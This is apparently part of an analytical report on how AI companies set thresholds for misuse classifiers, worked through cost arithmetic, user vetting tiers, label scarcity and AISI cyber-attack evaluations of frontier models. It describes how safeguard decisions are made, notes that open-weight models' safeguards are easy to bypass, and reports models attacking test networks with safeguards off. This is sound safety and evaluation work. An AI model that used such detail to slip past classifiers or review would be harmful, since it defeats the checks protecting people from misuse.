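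Suppose that, for a certain type of request, 0.1% of those from vetted users and 5% of those from anonymous users are malicious. (The figures are invented.) If answering a malicious request costs 100 times as much as blocking a legitimate one, the cost formula gives a threshold of 1/101, or about 1%. The table shows the total cost for 1,000 requests, counting each blocked legitimate request as 1.

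| User | Posterior | Cost of answering all | Cost of blocking all | Optimal verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted | .001 | 100 | 999 | answer |
| Anonymous | .05 | 5,000 | 950 | block |

Applying the anonymous users' rule to vetted users adds a cost of 899, and applying the vetted users' rule to anonymous users adds 4,050. The verdicts for the two groups differ at any cost ratio between 19 and 999, so the company doesn't need to know the ratio precisely. Below 19 it should answer everyone, and above 999 it should block everyone.

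Cai and Wei's conditions guarantee that verdicts carry over from one group to the other only at a threshold of 1/2, so checking them would not reveal the conflict. Both posteriors lie far below 1/2, so answering everything is the rule with the fewest errors for both groups. For anonymous users, that rule is right 95% of the time, but its loss is more than five times that of blocking them.

The conflict appears once the costs enter the labels. If each malicious example counts 100 times, the posterior for vetted users becomes

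100 × .001 / (100 × .001 + .999) = .09,

and the same sum for anonymous users gives .84. These lie on opposite sides of 1/2. An operator who wants to use a theorem about agreeing verdicts has to check its conditions after this weighting.

A classifier that takes only the text as input must give both groups the same verdict. If half of the requests come from each group, the pooled posterior is .0255, so the best rule is to block everyone, with a loss of 974.5 per 1,000 requests. If the user's status is also an input, the company can answer the vetted half and block the rest, which reduces the loss to 525. Without that input, answering everyone is better than blocking everyone only when vetted users send more than about 82% of the requests.

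For this one request type, vetted status divides the odds of malice by about 53. Maity and colleagues' correction can represent this with a single indicator weighted −4. That indicator would suffice for all requests if vetting reduced the odds by the same factor for each. But the access tiers are based on the assumption that the reduction varies by activity, since vetting opens up the development of attack code but not extortion, and a trusted biologist gets no extra help with network attacks. The correction therefore needs a separate weight for each combination of tier and activity. The company could also give the rules for the user's tier to a guard model that reads policies.

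The threshold also depends on how bad a false alarm is for the user. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it, which Anthropic considers far better for the user than a refusal. If this made a false alarm a fifth as bad, the threshold would fall from about 1% to 0.2%, and it would make sense to flag many more requests. Anthropic reports that the classifiers trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even if 49 in 50 of those sessions were harmless, the flags would be justified at the original ratio of 100.

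### When a stronger model makes an answer dangerous

The fallback to Opus 4.8 also implies that the same answer can be acceptable from a weak model and too dangerous from a strong one. Let q be the probability that a user is malicious, and h the probability that the model would give a malicious user real help, beyond what that person could easily get elsewhere. If answering counts as harmful only when the user is malicious and gets such help, the posterior is

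η = q · h.

For anonymous users, q = .05. With a weak model and h = .1, the posterior is .005, which is below the .01 threshold, so the company should answer. With a stronger model and h = .9, the posterior is .045, so the company should block. The decision changes when h reaches about .2. For vetted users, the posterior cannot exceed .001, so the company should answer however capable the model becomes.

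Whether old labels remain usable after a new model release depends on what reviewers recorded. Labels for malicious intent are still usable, because a stronger model changes only how much damage a malicious user can do, but the company has to penalize missed cases more heavily. If reviewers instead labelled whether the old model's answer was dangerous, their labels describe a model that the company no longer runs. The ranking of requests by danger may also change, because a stronger model adds little when explaining a basic term but may help much more with a request that requires days of skilled work.

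Anthropic's treatment of biology shows such a change. The company had long blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to bioweapons. With Fable 5, it redirected most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real scientific work. Users notice the same policy in cybersecurity. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) quotes a notice from a flagged session that Opus 4.8 took over: Opus 5.5 "is more capable and has stronger safeguards as a result".

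The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how quickly models' abilities change. It builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them without human help. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

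OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that successful runs cost a median of $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

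A jump from no successes to only successes exaggerates the pace of improvement, because a model either takes over the network or doesn't. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, shows a smaller gain between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Success rose from 17% to 39% on hard challenges and from 27% to 59% on end-to-end attacks, while neither model solved a challenge in the top category. AISI also ran its tests with the models' cyber safeguards off, and a misconfiguration affected the tests. None of these tests measures h directly, since they measure what a model can do alone rather than what a malicious user gains from one answer. The results still make it unsafe to assume that h for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to its successors.

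AISI also estimates the *time horizon* of frontier models, which is the length of the tasks they can complete reliably, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. In November 2025, AISI had estimated 8 months. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about sixfold in a year, so year-old labels of dangerous answers describe the answers of much weaker models.

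The extra help from an answer can also shrink. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that models anyone can download trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. The downloadable models' safeguards are easy to bypass. Once an attacker can get the same help from such a model, h for the closed model falls, and by this calculation the company may have reason to answer again. The best verdict on an unchanged request could therefore go from "answer" to "block" and back within a year or so.

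### Labels that the company doesn't have

The statistical corrections need labels from the target, which are unusually hard to collect for misuse. A request for attack code may not show whether the sender owns the system or has permission to test it, so even a human reviewer may not be able to label it correctly. Adding the chatbot's answer may not help either, because the answer reflects the request and adds no independent evidence about the sender. When Lin and colleagues gave their toxicity classifier both the request and the answer, F1 rose only from .721 to .726, less than the variation between runs.

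Confirmed cases are also scarce. In the worked example, a random sample of 300 requests from vetted users has a 74% chance of containing no malicious ones. Finding none would be just enough for the company to be fairly confident about answering vetted users in general, because 300 harmless requests in a row would occur only about 5% of the time if the true rate were at the 1% threshold. However, it would not help the company identify which vetted users are malicious. Collecting 50 examples of misuse from vetted users would take about 50,000 correctly labelled requests.

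Reviewers mostly see requests that the classifier has flagged, which produces *selectively observed labels*. Suppose 200 of 100,000 requests are malicious and the classifier sends 2,000 to reviewers, including 100 of the malicious ones. If the reviewers confirm those 100 and the company treats everything else as harmless, it will estimate the rate of misuse at 0.1%, half the true rate. It will also train the next classifier to pass the kinds of requests this one missed. Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen requests that the classifier had passed to have a 95% chance of finding at least one malicious request.

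*ToxicChat* has a mild form of this problem. In the first stage of labelling, Lin and colleagues treated the 4,668 requests below their Perspective threshold as harmless and labelled only the other 2,931 by hand. In the trial, this filtering missed one of 48 toxic requests, which is reassuring, but with so few cases the true share of misses could be as high as 11%.

A company that blocks a request also never learns what the user would have done with the answer, so it can observe actual harm only after requests it allowed. In the worked example, the company blocks all anonymous requests of this type. If the share of malicious ones fell from 5% to 0.5%, it should start answering them, but it would have no outcomes from which to detect the change.

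The theorems also assume that the target does not change while the operator studies it, but people who want to misuse a model can change their behaviour in response to what its classifiers block.

### Identity checks, account history and human review

A company can get some of the missing facts by asking for them. Individuals who apply for Anthropic's Defense tier must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and describe their security work. For the Red Team tier, an in-house team must also provide evidence of its experience and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This approval matters because a genuine security professional can still attack a system without permission. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) likewise argues that risk depends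 on the user, signals of trust and the level of access, as well as the model.

Identity checks help only while the vetted person controls the account. If half of an intruder's requests were malicious, the posterior for vetted accounts would pass the 1% threshold once intruders sent 1.8% of those accounts' traffic. This is a good reason for the strict login rules in both programmes. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individual users of its most permissive models to use *phishing-resistant* logins, which a fake website cannot capture. Anthropic requires them for its upper two tiers and will extend the rule to the Defense tier on 15 December.

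Evidence from the rest of the account can change whether the company should block a request that is ambiguous by itself. Given how bad each kind of error is in the example, blocking is right when the odds of malice exceed 1 to 100. For a vetted user, the odds start at 1 to 999. If the account's history shows a pattern that is 20 times as common among malicious vetted users as among legitimate ones, the odds rise to about 1 to 50, and the company should block. For an anonymous user, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the company needs evidence that lowers them by a factor of more than 5 before it answers.

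A company has to keep records to collect such evidence. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for all traffic on models of Fable 5's class, partly to detect attacks that stretch over many requests. OpenAI warns that it may limit its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them, for example when it has agreed not to store a customer's data. Anthropic makes exceptions for some organisations with such agreements, and has to rely more on the initial vetting for them.

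Human reviewers can weigh evidence that a classifier doesn't use. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires human review of automated flags by default. The programme was largely unavailable through one of Amazon's cloud services because that service did not yet support human review. A company should also send reviewers a random sample of requests that the classifier did not flag, so that they can find misses as well as false alarms.

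Vetting disadvantages people outside the programme. In the worked example, 95% of the blocked anonymous requests are legitimate. An independent researcher, however skilled, can join Anthropic's Defense tier but not its Red Team tier. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. OpenAI says that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves is neither practical nor appropriate, and wants to rely on objective, increasingly automated checks. Such checks make decisions more predictable, but OpenAI still chooses the criteria.

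Even with vetting, new labels are needed when the model changes. A company could keep a fixed set of requests and, for each release, have security experts judge how much the new model's answers would help an attacker, then compare the results with those for the old model. The set should include requests just below the old threshold and difficult tasks on which the old model failed, because those verdicts are most likely to change. The experts need access with the safeguards off, since a blocked answer doesn't show what the model can do. AISI had that kind of access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it.
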